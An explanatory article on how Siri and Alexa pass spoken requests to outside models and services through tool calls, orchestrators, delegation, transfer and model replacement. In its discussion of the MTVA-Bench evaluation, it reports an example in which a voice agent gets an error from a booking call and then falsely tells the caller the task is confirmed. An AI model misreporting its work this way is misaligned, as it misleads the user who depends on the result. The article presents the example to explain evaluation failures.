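# How voice assistants hand requests to outside language models and plugins

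## How a spoken request becomes a call to another program

A voice assistant, like Apple's Siri or Amazon's Alexa, is software that works out what a speaker wants and then answers aloud or carries out a task, such as starting a timer, playing a song, or sending a message. Amazon does not control restaurant reservations and Apple does not own ChatGPT, so both assistants pass some requests to other companies' programs. A hand-off is the passing of all or part of a request to an outside model or service.

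The outside program may be an ordinary service with a fixed set of functions, such as a booking site, or a large language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply to text. Language models can answer questions, and they are also good at turning loose everyday English, such as "book a table for four near the office at seven", into exact instructions for other software. This second ability has changed how assistants work inside.

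### From sound to text

Before a voice assistant can hand off a request, the device has to detect that someone is talking to it. An Apple article on how its devices detect the words "Siri" and "Hey Siri" describes a series of checks, each requiring more computation than the last. A small neural network runs all the time on a low-power chip and discards any audio without the wake word. When it finds a likely match, a larger network examines the same snippet, and on a personal device such as an iPhone a further check compares the voice with the owner's. A last stage analyzes the whole sentence, because "seriously" and "cereal" sound enough like the wake word to pass the earlier checks, and because people sometimes talk about Siri without talking to it. On recent hardware, all of these checks run on the device.

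Speech recognition then turns the sound into text, while another component judges when the speaker has finished. The assistant interprets the text, acts on it, composes a reply and sends that to a speech synthesizer, which reads it out. Engineers call this chain a cascade, and *MTVA-Bench* (Mishra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the usual design for voice agents in production. The program in the middle of a cascade receives a transcript instead of the audio, so if the recognizer wrote "five" for "four", the program has to work with "five".

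Some newer models take in speech and produce speech directly. *Voice Agents*, a survey by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), credits such models with keeping tone of voice and overlapping talk, which a transcript loses. However, the decisions between input and output become harder to inspect. These models still need a structured way to reach other programs, and one in the survey, Qwen3.5-Omni, has a function-call interface for this. Siri AI, the version of Siri that Apple announced in June 2026, starts in the traditional way. According to TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that’s profoundly more capable'* (2026), which covers Apple executives' on-stage explanation of the design that month, speech recognition first turns the query into text, and every later step follows from that text.

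### Intents and slots

For most of the 2010s an assistant interpreted the transcript by matching it to an entry on a fixed list. Amazon's *Create the Interaction Model for Your Skill* still documents the method. A developer who wants to connect a service to Alexa declares a set of intents, each of which stands for one action a user may ask for. An intent can have slots, which are the blanks that the user's words fill in. The developer also writes sample utterances, the sentences that people will probably say. (Amazon calls the finished connection a skill. Other makers have other names, and plugin will do for all of them.)

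A restaurant plugin might declare an intent named BookTable with slots for party size, place and time, and list "book a table for {partySize} near {place} at {time}" among its samples. The example request matches that sample word for word. Alexa then sends the restaurant's web service a short structured message with the intent's name and the three values. The service makes the booking and returns a line of text for Alexa to speak. If the user leaves out the time, Alexa can ask a question the developer wrote in advance, and it keeps asking until every required slot has a value.

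*Just ASK* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2017), Amazon's own account of the system, compares an intent to a function in a program and its slots to the function's parameters. The system compiles the developer's sample sentences into a recognizer that is certain to match every one of them, and a statistical model works alongside it to cover similar sentences. A developer needs only a handful of examples and no knowledge of speech technology. The developer's service receives only the intents it declared, and Amazon could swap in better models without breaking existing skills.

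Problems arise when the user rephrases the request. "Could you get the four of us in somewhere by work, sevenish?" is the same request, but it omits "book" and "table", calls the office "work", and moves the number to a different part of the sentence. To address this, Amazon's *Best Practices for Sample Utterances and Custom Slot Type Values* tells developers to include every phrasing they can think of in their samples, even variants as close as "what's" and "what is". It says only that the system will generalize to phrases that differ "in minor ways" from those listed.

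*On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling*, by the Amazon researchers Sengupta, Krone and Mansour (2021), shows how much a small change in wording could reduce a model's accuracy. The researchers trained a strong model of the time on a standard collection of flight requests, then had trained annotators reword the test sentences without changing the slot values. For example, "book a flight from San Jose to NYC" might become "reserve a flight from San Jose to NYC". The model picked the right intent for 97.9 percent of the original sentences, but for only 77.8 percent of the paraphrases and 76.8 percent of the sentences with synonyms. Rewording reduced slot-filling accuracy less.

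A shortage of training data caused part of that weakness. When Sengupta and colleagues added machine-made paraphrases to the training set, accuracy on both kinds of rewording rose above 91 percent. But better training cannot help with a request that no developer foresaw. If the speaker adds "and somewhere my vegetarian sister would like", BookTable has no slot for that preference, so the assistant never passes it to the restaurant service.

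### Tool definitions and tool calls

In the newer design the developer describes the function and leaves the phrasing to a language model. *Extending FunctionGemma for Practical On-Device Mobile Function Calling* (2026) sums up the change: a single model, given a list of available tools and the user's words, takes the place of the old chain of intent classifier and slot filler. A tool here is any function that the surrounding software is able to run. For the restaurant service, a definition might look like this:

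```json
{
  "name": "book_table",
  "description": "Books a restaurant table. Use only when the user asks for a booking, not for suggestions.",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "near": { "type": "string", "description": "Street address to search around" },
      "party_size": { "type": "integer" },
      "time": { "type": "string", "description": "Local date and time of the booking" },
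      "wishes": { "type": "string", "description": "Diet, seating or other requests" }
    },
    "required": ["near", "party_size", "time"]
  }
}
```

The definition contains no sample sentences. The model reads it together with the transcript and produces a tool call, a structured message that names the function and supplies its arguments:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "call_17",
  "name": "book_table",
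  "input": {
    "near": "18 Mill Street",
    "party_size": 4,
    "time": "2026-12-08T19:00"
  }
}
```

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses this layout; OpenAI's has much the same parts under other labels. Two of the three values are not in the spoken sentence. Other software must have given the model the office address and today's date, and the model then took "seven" to mean this evening. The rephrased request, with "sevenish" and "by work", should lead to the same call. The model can now also write the sister's diet into the optional "wishes" field.

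The newer design is less sensitive to wording, but wording can still affect the result. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026), a benchmark paper on small models, cites earlier work in which results shifted when users rephrased a request or developers added tools that resembled each other. OpenAI advises developers to describe each function so fully that an intern could use it correctly from the description alone, and suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn. OpenAI's software inserts these definitions into the text the model reads before it answers, so each one takes up room there and adds to the developer's recurring input charges.

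### Who runs the call

At this point nobody has booked anything. The tool call is a piece of text, and Anthropic's *How tool use works* is blunt about it: "The model never runs anything on its own." The running falls to the orchestrator, the software around the model that gathers context, picks a model, executes the tool calls and returns the results. For the restaurant request it goes through these steps:

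1. The orchestrator sends the model the transcript, the useful context (the office address, the date) and the list of tool definitions.
2. The model writes the call to book_table and stops.
3. The orchestrator checks that the function exists and that the arguments fit the definition. It can also apply rules of its own, such as asking the user to confirm before it spends money.
4. It contacts the booking service in the ordinary way, as one program contacts another. The model sees none of the code that does this.
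5. It adds the service's reply to the conversation, tagged with the identifier call_17 so that the model can match the answer to the call.
6. The model continues from there. It may write another call, or it may write the sentence that the synthesizer will speak.

If the service replies that nothing is free at seven but a table is open at a quarter past, the orchestrator passes that back to the model as the result. The model can then ask the user to choose or, if the maker allows it, write a second call with the new time. The orchestrator can also return an error message when a call is malformed, for example because a required argument is missing. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude will then try again two or three times with corrections before it apologizes to the user.

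The check in step 3 covers only the format of the arguments. OpenAI, for example, has a strict mode that makes the model's arguments match the declared format. If the definition requires a whole number for the party size, this kind of check will reject "a few" but accept five when the speaker said four.

Sometimes two companies split the orchestrator's work. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and an application that enables them usually receives only the finished answer and a record of what ran. Software outside the model still executes the tools, but that software belongs to the model's provider, so the assistant's maker can inspect and block less of what it does.

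Choosing a function is therefore a small part of getting the table. Xu and colleagues distinguish between selecting a tool, running it, and confirming that the world changed as the user wanted, and they criticize evaluations for often conflating these steps. The results in *MTVA-Bench* support the distinction. Mishra and colleagues tested seven language models on simulated phone calls covering 490 scenarios, with a mock service that responded to the arguments each model sent. Six of the seven came within 6.4 percentage points of each other at picking the right tool, but their overall scores were spread across 24.4 points. Most of that gap came from wrong values, function calls in the wrong order, broken rules, and what the models said around those calls. In the paper's opening example, an agent picks the correct function for moving a parcel delivery, passes a garbled tracking number, and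 gets an error back, then tells the caller, who has no way to know otherwise, that everything is confirmed. The test shows where failures occur but not how often they happen on real calls, because it leaves out audio and timing and uses another language model as the caller.

Both large assistants now have an orchestrator of this kind. In Siri AI, Apple's "system orchestrator" builds the prompt, the text sent to the model, and chooses whether a model on the device or a larger one on a server will handle it. According to Apple (2026), the orchestrator also draws on an index of the user's own content and a component called App Toolbox, both of which run entirely on the device. Amazon built its equivalent for Alexa+, the language-model version of Alexa. Amazon explained at the launch that language models cannot operate other companies' services by default, so its engineers wrote a layer that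 makes the calls and can chain several together. In Amazon's example, which is similar to the one here, Alexa+ books a lunch and then texts the plan to a friend.

### Why an assistant's maker goes outside

An orchestrator can call functions that belong to any company. The most obvious reason to use another company's function is that the assistant's maker doesn't own what the user wants. For example, only a restaurant or its booking agent can promise a table. OpenTable, which takes bookings for more than 60,000 restaurants, was among the first partners for Alexa+. In *Introducing AI-native SDKs for Alexa+* (Yoshitake, 2025), OpenTable's technology chief gave access to more than 600 million Alexa devices as the motive for the partnership. Where a company has no suitable interface for other programs, Amazon has Alexa+ operate the company's website as a person would.

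Assistants also call other programs to get information the language model didn't learn in training, such as events after its training data ends or the contents of a private database. Amazon signed up the Associated Press, Reuters and more than 200 other outlets so that Alexa+ could answer questions about the news.

A company may also hand off requests because another company has a better model. Alexa+ uses Anthropic's Claude as well as Amazon's own Nova models, and matches each request to one of them by weighing speed against accuracy. Apple had a first rebuild of Siri working in 2025, but judged it not good enough and started over. The new version, Siri AI, uses a family of models that Apple describes as custom-built in collaboration with Google. Apple can use Google's ability this way without handing off requests. They go to Apple's model under software that Apple has signed, even though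 the largest of the models runs on machines in Google's cloud.

Cost is another reason for this approach. Kumar and colleagues recall that Amazon's kit for making skills came about because its own teams wanted voice features much faster than its language specialists could build them. Opening the kit to outsiders moved much of the work and expense to thousands of other companies.

An outside model may answer a single request (delegation), handle the next several turns of the conversation (transfer), or replace the assistant's own model entirely (model replacement).

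### From skills to language models

Amazon launched Alexa in 2014, three years after Apple first released Siri, and soon let outside developers add skills to it. By November 2017 there were more than 25,000 skills, and Google and Microsoft had released similar developer kits. Users had to remember each skill's name and a set phrase, "Alexa, ask [skill] to [do something]". *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces*, a post on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's technology chief, calls this phrasing familiar but unnatural. OpenAI made function calling a standard feature of its models in 2023, and Anthropic followed in 2024. In December 2024 Apple connected Siri, which had hundreds of millions of users, to ChatGPT, allowing it to send questions to another company's language model. Amazon announced Alexa+ in February 2025, with tools that let companies describe their functions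 instead of supplying sample sentences. Apple announced Siri AI in June 2026 and released it as a beta with its version 27 systems. The older design is still in use. When Alexa+ arrived, Amazon kept existing skills running on the original Alexa and continued to accept new ones there.

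## Four ways to bring an outside model into an assistant

An assistant can involve another company's program in a dinner booking to very different degrees. A booking service may receive an address, a party size and a time, and return a confirmation. Or another company's language model may read the user's messages to find out where the office is, pick the restaurant, and compose every sentence the assistant speaks. People call both of these an integration. Four questions tell such cases apart:

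- Who sees the context, meaning the conversation so far and any personal data that the assistant has looked up for the request?
- Who holds the tools?
- Who speaks to the user?
- Who handles the next thing the user says?

A model never runs a function itself, so "holding" a tool here means that the model has the tool's definition and the orchestrator will run the calls the model writes.

In a tool call such as book_table, the assistant's own model writes the call and the reply, and the booking service receives only the address, the number and the time. The service could run its own language model behind the function without changing the assistant's side of the exchange.

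In a delegation, an outside model answers one request and the assistant presents the answer. For example, a user asks Siri what a vegetarian should order at an Ethiopian restaurant, Siri sends the question to ChatGPT, and Siri shows the reply in its own window. If the user then says "set a reminder for seven", Siri handles that request as usual.

A transfer lasts longer, because an outside agent (a language model with its own instructions and tools) takes over the conversation until it hands control back. Suppose the restaurant has such an agent. It asks whether the party wants to sit inside or on the terrace. When the user chooses the terrace, the agent mentions a minimum spend and waits for the user to agree. During this exchange, the assistant only relays messages between the two.

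In model replacement, an outside model takes the place of the assistant's own model and receives the assistant's instructions and tool definitions. The user may not notice the change, because they still talk to Siri and hear Siri's voice, but another company's model works out which office they mean and writes the call to book_table.

| | Who sees the context | Who holds the tools | Who speaks | Who handles the next turn |
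|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool call | The assistant's model; the outside service gets only the arguments | The assistant's model | The assistant, in its own words | The assistant |
| Delegation | The outside model gets the request and whatever the assistant attaches | The assistant keeps the device's tools; the outside model may have its own | The assistant, presenting the outside model's answer | The assistant |
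| Transfer | The outside agent sees its own part of the conversation and whatever the assistant passes along | The outside agent has its own; the assistant keeps the device's | The outside agent, sometimes with its own personality | The outside agent, until it gives the conversation back |
| Model replacement | The outside model sees what the assistant's own model would have seen | The outside model; the assistant's orchestrator still runs the calls | The assistant's voice, with the outside model's words | The outside model, under the assistant's name |

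Which row a product belongs in depends on how the assistant uses the text the outside model returns, not on the form of the message. Suppose a maker gives its model a function called ask_chatgpt, with the question as its only argument, so that every use of ChatGPT is technically a tool call. ChatGPT has served as a tool if the assistant's own model checks the returned text against the user's calendar and writes a new answer, but the assistant has delegated the request if it passes the text on as ChatGPT's answer.

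### The parts of Siri AI

Siri AI is a useful test of these distinctions because Apple has described its parts separately. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software engineering, explained the design to journalists on the day of the June 2026 announcement, and 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* quotes him at length. The system orchestrator finds personal content such as messages and photos through the index of Spotlight, the search system on Apple's devices. Apple says it can also find content from other companies' apps if their developers connect them to Spotlight. The orchestrator uses the App Toolbox to access actions inside apps, and it can use whatever is on the screen when the user makes a request.

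One of Apple's examples is finding a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message. The orchestrator searches the index for the message, and a model receives a prompt that combines the question with the search results. If the user then wants to save the restaurant's name in Notes, Siri needs an action from the App Toolbox.

Apple says that the index and the toolbox run entirely on the device, but a message that the search finds can presumably still go to a server as part of a prompt. Apple mentions personal data in requests that its servers handle, and promises that the servers don't store the data or show it to anyone.

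Five models sit under the orchestrator, and Apple calls them the third generation of its Apple Foundation Models, or AFM. Two run on the device. AFM 3 Core has 3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and AFM 3 Core Advanced has 20 billion. Twenty billion parameters would use too much of a phone's working memory, so the full model stays in flash storage. For each prompt, a small part of the model selects the groups of parameters that suit the request, and the device loads only those. Between 1 and 4 billion are active at a time. The larger model still needs recent hardware, such as an iPhone 17 Pro or a Mac with an M3 chip and 12 gigabytes of memory.

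The other three models run on servers. AFM 3 Cloud handles everyday requests, a separate model makes and edits images, and AFM 3 Cloud Pro handles the hardest requests, including those that need a series of tool calls. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president for AI, told the journalists that the goal is to match each request to the model that gives the best response with the least delay. Answers about current events also rely on Apple's World Knowledge Service, an information source the company has built over many years.

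Apple had human graders compare the new models with the old ones. On text prompts, they preferred AFM 3 Cloud 64.7 percent of the time and its 2025 predecessor 8.7 percent of the time. AFM 3 Cloud Pro improved overall satisfaction with text answers by roughly another 10 percent in relative terms. These comparisons cover only Apple's own models. In *iOS and iPadOS 27*, a long MacStories review, Viticci (2026) judges Apple's models well behind the best American models and would not replace ChatGPT with Siri AI for anything beyond a simple factual question. For Viticci, Siri AI's advantage is that it comes with the device, has information about the user's life, and can act in the user's apps.

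An outside company can supply a stronger model fairly easily, but it is much less likely to be able to reproduce the index and the app actions, which depend on Apple's control of the operating system. This makes supplying a model for use under Siri's orchestrator attractive to other model makers.

### Claude as a Siri extension

On September 13, 2026, a developer who posts as pdfu showed two ways to connect an outside model to Siri AI. Both use private frameworks, code that Apple includes in iOS 27 and macOS 27 but does not offer to other developers. One, Model Delegation, is part of App Intents, the framework through which apps declare actions that Siri can use. It lets Claude appear as a Siri extension, just as ChatGPT already does, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026).

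TechSpot's *A hidden feature suggests Apple might let you replace Siri* (2026) describes how the developer pdfu opened the "Search or Ask" bar on a Mac, picked Claude from the "Ask" menu and asked for a reminder. Claude interpreted the request and passed it back, and Siri created the entry in the Reminders app. TechSpot attributes this split to the privacy risk of letting an outside model into a system app. That is plausible, but Apple has not explained the design.

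Another request in the demonstration was for a CSV file, a plain-text format for tables. Siri AI cannot produce one, so Claude made the file itself and returned it. *Siri-Unterbau* (Nicolas, 2026), an article on the German site ifun.de, describes the same split, in which Siri carries out system actions and the outside model handles what it can do alone.

By the four questions, this is delegation. Claude received a request, Siri kept the tools that act on the device, and the result came back through Siri. The reminder stretches the definition a little because Claude returned an interpretation for Siri to act on, not an answer for the user to read. It still meets the important condition, since Claude could propose a reminder but could not create one.

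A simple reminder needs no context beyond the sentence itself, but "Remind me to call the restaurant Ana recommended" does. If Claude receives only that sentence, it cannot identify the restaurant, so it must either return the phrase for Siri to look up or ask the user. Siri could instead attach Ana's message to the request, which would let Claude identify the restaurant but would also send part of a private conversation to Anthropic's servers. The accounts of the demonstration do not make clear how much context Model Delegation sends.

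What handles the next turn is also less certain than the table suggests. If Claude stays selected in the menu, the user's next request also goes to Claude, and repeated delegations start to work like a transfer.

### An outside model in place of Siri's own

In pdfu's other demonstration, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 took over the job of Apple's server model. The mechanism is Inference Providing. Inference is the running of a trained model to get an output, and an inference provider is a component that supplies this service to the rest of the system. It plugs into a part of the operating system named Model Manager Services. From Nicolas's description, together with the way tool calls work in general, a request would go through these steps:

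1. Siri receives the user's words and prepares a prompt, as it would for Apple's server model. The prompt contains the planning instructions that Apple wrote for Siri and the definitions of the available tools.
2. Model Manager Services sends the prompt to GPT-5.6.
3. GPT-5.6 decides which tools the request needs and writes the calls.
4. Apple's software runs the calls on the device and returns the results to GPT-5.6. Nicolas points out that these results can contain personal data.
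5. GPT-5.6 writes further calls or a final answer.
6. Siri shows the answer in its own interface or reads it out in its own voice.

The two demonstrations differ in which system plans the action. With Model Delegation, Claude returned a request for a reminder and Siri determined how to fulfill it. With Inference Providing, GPT-5.6 had the list of Siri's tools, chose among them, and received the result of each call before choosing the next. Apple's software carries out the action in both cases, so they can sound alike. TechSpot, for example, describes the server-model swap as the outside model processing a task and then handing it to Siri to execute.

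Suppose the user says, "Tell everyone coming to dinner that we've moved to half past seven." This requires finding the dinner in the calendar, reading the guest list, matching the names to phone numbers and sending the messages. Under delegation, Claude could pass back something like "message the dinner guests about the new time", and Siri would do the rest without giving Claude the guests' names. Under model replacement, GPT-5.6 plans the task itself, so it has to see the calendar entry to make its second call and the phone numbers to make its third.

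The same feature makes replacement more capable. OpenAI's model would do the reasoning, and Siri AI would keep the index and app actions that Viticci values. An extension adds a second assistant next to Siri, and the user has to remember which one to ask. A replacement model could improve the response to every request it receives, even when the user never thinks about models.

The outside model would not handle every request, however. The demonstration replaced Apple's server model, but the orchestrator handles some requests with a model on the device, and those would presumably still go to Apple's model. A user who had set Siri to use GPT-5.6 could therefore hear one answer from Apple's small model and the next from OpenAI's large one, both in the same voice.

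### What Apple has opened to users

Neither mechanism was available to ordinary users when pdfu showed them. Nicolas noted at the time that the "Ask…" menu in macOS 27 still offered only ChatGPT as an alternative to Siri. Two weeks later, MacRumors' *Switch Siri AI for ChatGPT on Your Mac* (2026) described ChatGPT as answering only if the user specifically asks for it. The demonstrations prove that the released systems contain working code for both connections, but Apple may still not offer it, since companies also build such code for internal testing or for plans they later drop.

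*Siri AI opens to third-party apps in iOS 27.3 beta* (Hardy, 2026) reports that developers can begin connecting their apps to Siri AI in Apple's November 3 beta. A connected app adds to what Siri can use, but Siri's own model still does the planning. As of early December 2026, there was no public sign that Apple had opened Model Delegation or Inference Providing to other developers.

Apple's June 2026 announcement of Siri AI presents an assistant that runs on Apple's models, and it never mentions ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Contrary to a widespread account, it doesn't include a choice of models for Siri. That idea circulated in June as a report about unreleased software, which iClarified's *Apple Has Built a Framework for Third-Party AI Models in Siri [Report]* (2026) calls an internal framework.

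### When another agent takes the next turns

Amazon has described something closer to a transfer. At the launch of Alexa+, it offered developers a preview of the Alexa AI Multi-Agent SDK, a software development kit that lets a company present its own agent alongside Alexa. The company's agent has its own personality and style of interaction, and Amazon's framework coordinates the agents. Yoshitake names the music generator Suno as a partner.

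Amazon's other kit for the same assistant, the Action SDK, instead has Alexa conduct the whole conversation and send function calls to the outside service. For example, Alexa+ can tell a user that tickets for a favorite artist have dropped to the right price, then buy them through Ticketmaster using a payment method stored with Amazon. This approach is less suited to making a song with Suno. The user listens, asks for a slower chorus, listens again, and wants the second verse back the way it was. Only the agent that made the song can do much with that last request. To turn each remark into a function call, Alexa would need to keep track of Suno's work as closely as Suno does.

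A transfer makes sense when the user's replies mean something only inside the task. But the assistant still has to listen. "Stop" might mean stop the song or end the session, and "set a timer for ten minutes" is clearly for Alexa. Some component has to examine every turn and decide whether the outside agent should get it. The agent also needs a way to signal that it has finished. Yoshitake's announcement doesn't specify these rules or how much of the earlier conversation the agent receives.

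It also says that Alexa+ "will interact with these agents on behalf of customers", which sounds more like delegation, with Alexa as the go-between. The kit may well support both. The math tutor in the same announcement differs from both. Amazon built that agent itself and had it use functions from Wolfram, which makes mathematics software. Wolfram's part consists of tool calls, even if a pupil talks to the tutor for twenty turns.

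Siri has a feature that works much like a transfer, although the user has to start it from a menu. In the Siri app for iOS 27, a long press on the input field brings up "Ask…", with a choice between Siri and ChatGPT. After the switch, ChatGPT handles the conversation. According to Mendes in *Siri AI app on iOS 27 lets users easily switch*, neither assistant in the summer 2026 beta could see the messages the user had exchanged with the other. Someone who planned a birthday dinner with Siri and then switched to ChatGPT for help with a toast would have had to tell ChatGPT whose birthday it was.

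Closing and reopening the app also brought Siri back, even in a conversation where the user had selected ChatGPT. Mendes could not tell whether this was a bug. iGeeksBlog's *I tried using ChatGPT inside the new Siri AI app* reports the same reversion. Its tester could switch smoothly from ChatGPT back to Siri in the middle of a conversation, but when the tester asked Siri to "Switch to ChatGPT", the phone left the conversation and opened the separate ChatGPT app.

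It is unclear whether the version Apple released in September still loses the context. Using ChatGPT through Siri does not have to cause this loss. PhoneArena's *With iOS 26, Siri can do five things that it couldn't before* reports an example Apple gave for the previous system, in which a user asks for good karaoke songs, lets ChatGPT answer, and then says "Play the third one." This can work only if the list from ChatGPT reaches whatever software starts the music.

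One argument for keeping the two histories separate is privacy. A conversation with Siri AI may include details from the user's email, and a person who picks ChatGPT from a menu for one question has not clearly agreed to send the whole conversation to OpenAI. An assistant could ask which parts to share, but that would interrupt the user again. Mendes does not say whether Apple kept the histories separate for this reason or had not finished the feature.

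### Whether a model built with Google is an outside model

Google helped build Apple's new models, and many people have concluded from this that Siri is now Google's Gemini model under another name. If that were so, every Siri AI request that needs a server would be a hand-off to Google.

Google's contribution is substantial. According to TechRadar, the diagram Federighi used on stage marked every model as a joint development and only the layers above the models as Apple's own work. Subramanya said Apple trained four of the five models on proprietary data and refined them with outputs from Google's most advanced Gemini models. AFM 3 Cloud Pro is similar in quality to those Gemini models, Subramanya said, and it runs on Nvidia chips in Google's cloud. Willison, a programmer who writes widely read notes on language models, calls what runs there "Gemini models".

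Federighi said that Siri AI uses none of the models Google deploys to its own customers, nor the systems Google uses to deploy them. He said it also contains no code from the Gemini app and does not rely on Google Search. iDrop News' *Siri Isn't Gemini* goes further and calls the result "pure Apple", which is hard to reconcile with Apple's own account of how it made the models.

The table of four questions cannot show on its own whether a model is outside, because Apple's server model receives the context and has access to the tools, just as an outside model in its place would. The answer also depends on the definition of "outside", and there are at least three possibilities. A model could count as outside because another company helped make it, because it runs on another company's machines, or because another company controls the service that receives the request.

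Whether a request has been handed off depends on who controls the system that receives it. AFM 3 Cloud Pro runs inside Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for private requests, which Apple extended to Google's data centers. Apple's devices will connect only to software that Apple has signed, and Apple says that no one, including Apple, can access the data. If those protections work as described, Google supplies the machines but never receives the request, so by this test AFM 3 Cloud Pro is Apple's own model. Sending the same question from Siri to Google's public Gemini service would be delegation, even if the two models gave identical answers.

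The other two tests help answer different questions, though they don't determine whether a request to Siri is a request to Google. Who helped make the models matters for judging how much Apple depends on a competitor, particularly since TechRadar reports that Apple will update them with Google's future work. A model refined on Gemini's outputs may also have picked up some of Gemini's mistakes.

Alexa+ uses an outside model whenever it uses Claude, which Anthropic develops and sells under its own name. Where Claude plans Alexa's tool calls, the arrangement is model replacement, and the user hears Alexa throughout.

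### Swapping models inside an app

Apple did announce a way to swap models in June 2026, but it is for app developers. The Foundation Models framework, a set of functions that lets apps use Apple's on-device model, now also works with other companies' models, including Claude and Gemini, according to AppleMagazine. Each model's provider has to support a common interface called LanguageModel, and Apple lists a developer session on how to bring a new provider to the framework. Because an app's code addresses every model in the same way, a developer can switch models by changing a single line, according to *Apple's Worldwide Developers Conference 2026* (codemeetai, 2026).

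Suppose a cooking app has a box labeled "What can I make with this?" Its developer starts with Apple's model, finds the recipes dull, and switches the box to Claude by changing a line of code. When a user types "leeks, eggs, half a lemon", the app sends that to Claude with the developer's instructions. Siri never receives the request, so it has nothing to hand off, and Claude gets neither Siri's planning instructions nor its list of tools. Siri still runs on Apple's models, whichever model the app uses.

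AppleMagazine calls the framework a "routing layer", which is accurate as long as the routing happens inside the app. The developer decides which model answers, perhaps months in advance. The feature resembles Inference Providing, since both let an outside company's model take the place of Apple's. This similarity may have helped spread the belief that Apple had announced a choice of models for Siri.

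A single request can involve both. Suppose the cooking app also offers Siri an action called SuggestRecipe, and the user says, "Siri, ask my cooking app what I can make with leeks." Siri's model writes a tool call with the ingredient as its argument. The app receives the call, asks Claude for a recipe, and returns the text for Siri to present. Siri's orchestrator handles this as an ordinary tool call and needs no information about the other company's model, even though the ingredient the user named reaches Anthropic.

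## How the assistant decides to pass a request on

A user who says "Siri, ask my cooking app what I can make with leeks" has already chosen the program that should answer. Most requests name no program, so the assistant's software has to choose. Routing is the decision about which model or service handles a request, and it takes four forms:

- The user names the model, as in "Ask ChatGPT to write a toast for my sister."
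- The assistant proposes a hand-off, and the user accepts or declines.
- The assistant decides silently, and the user may never learn which model wrote the answer.
- A weaker model tries first, and the software escalates the request to a stronger model if the attempt looks poor.

Researchers call this kind of escalation a cascade, though engineers also use that word for the chain from speech recognition to speech synthesis. Products mix the four forms. For example, when a small model on a phone fails to answer a question, the assistant can send the question on with or without asking the user first.

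### The rules for ChatGPT in Siri

The ChatGPT extension follows different rules depending on whether someone uses Siri AI. Siri AI is still an optional beta, so the extension can behave differently for two people with the same phone model and version of iOS 27.

The extension does nothing until the user enables it. After that, without Siri AI, a request goes through these steps, according to Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy*:

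1. Siri analyzes the request to see whether the user is explicitly asking for ChatGPT. Apple's example is "Ask ChatGPT to write a poem", which goes straight to ChatGPT.
2. If the user hasn't asked for ChatGPT, Siri judges whether ChatGPT might have a useful answer.
3. If so, Siri asks whether the user would like to use ChatGPT.
4. If the user agrees, Siri sends the request and presents the answer.

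The user can remove step 3 by turning off the Confirm Requests setting. Siri then sends a request without asking whenever the judgment in step 2 favors ChatGPT. On version 26, according to OpenAI's *Setting up ChatGPT with Apple Intelligence*, a request that starts with "Ask ChatGPT" also skips the confirmation, but Siri still asks before it sends photos or files.

With Siri AI, the user has to ask for ChatGPT explicitly before Siri will send it a prompt, a photo or a file. Apple's *Turn on ChatGPT on Mac* says the switch for turning off confirmation isn't available. Neither company's instructions make clear whether naming ChatGPT counts as confirmation or whether Siri still asks afterward. Siri AI also lacks the Setup Prompts switch, which stops the older Siri from suggesting ChatGPT to users who have disabled ChatGPT. Its absence is consistent with Siri no longer making such suggestions.

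A user without Siri AI might ask what a vegetarian should order at an Ethiopian restaurant. Because Siri suggests ChatGPT, even a user who has never thought of asking it about menus can get its answer, but they have to listen to a question and say yes before hearing anything useful. Turning off Confirm Requests removes that wait, along with the warning that the user's words are about to go to OpenAI. The judgment in step 2 can also favor ChatGPT too often, so that Siri keeps interrupting, or too rarely, so that the user gets a weak answer and no hint that a better one was available.

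The Siri AI rule prevents surprises because a question goes to ChatGPT only when the user asks for that. But the user now has to decide which questions to send, and must judge whether ChatGPT would do better before hearing either answer. Apple hasn't explained the change. One plausible reason is that the new Siri needs less help. iGeeksBlog describes ChatGPT's earlier role as a backup for complicated questions that Siri couldn't answer.

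According to The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri*, OpenAI expected billions in subscription revenue from the partnership and complains that users have to invoke ChatGPT by name. The complaint dates from before Siri AI's release, when Siri could also suggest ChatGPT by itself, so it fits the new rule better than the old one. OpenAI has a commercial interest, but its point is sound because people who don't think to ask for a model won't use it, even for questions it would answer better.

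Even when a request names an assistant, the software has to work out whether the user wants that assistant to answer. "How do I ask ChatGPT to forget something?" contains the words "ask ChatGPT to", as a command might, but it is a question about ChatGPT. iGeeksBlog's tester ran into a similar problem in the summer 2026 beta. The tester had selected ChatGPT in the Siri app and asked "Who are you?", and ChatGPT answered. The next question, "Is it the Siri app?", moved the conversation back to Siri, apparently because it contained Siri's name. The tester liked this, but it would be a routing error for someone in the middle of a long exchange with ChatGPT.

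### How Alexa+ picks a model

Alexa+ chooses which model to use without asking the user. "We pick the model that's right for the job," Panos Panay, the head of Amazon's devices business, told CNBC. Besides Nova and Claude, Alexa+ can pick specialized AI services, according to AWS's *Next-Generation Personal Assistant*. Amazon has called components that each handle one kind of task "experts."

Amazon hasn't publicly explained how Alexa+ chooses a model for each request. In TechRadar's *All your burning Alexa+ questions answered*, Daniel Rausch, the vice president in charge of Alexa, calls the Nova models "definitely where we start". This could mean that Alexa+ tries Nova first and sends Claude the requests Nova can't handle, but it could equally describe a general preference for Amazon's own models.

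With silent routing, the user doesn't have to answer a question or know anything about models. The router can also account for things the user can't see, such as how busy a server is. But a user who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model was weak or the router picked the wrong one. Amazon makes the choice even harder to notice by tuning every model to reflect Alexa's personality. According to the conference summary *AWS re:Invent 2025*, Amazon's engineers treat accurate routing as a major challenge in its own right.

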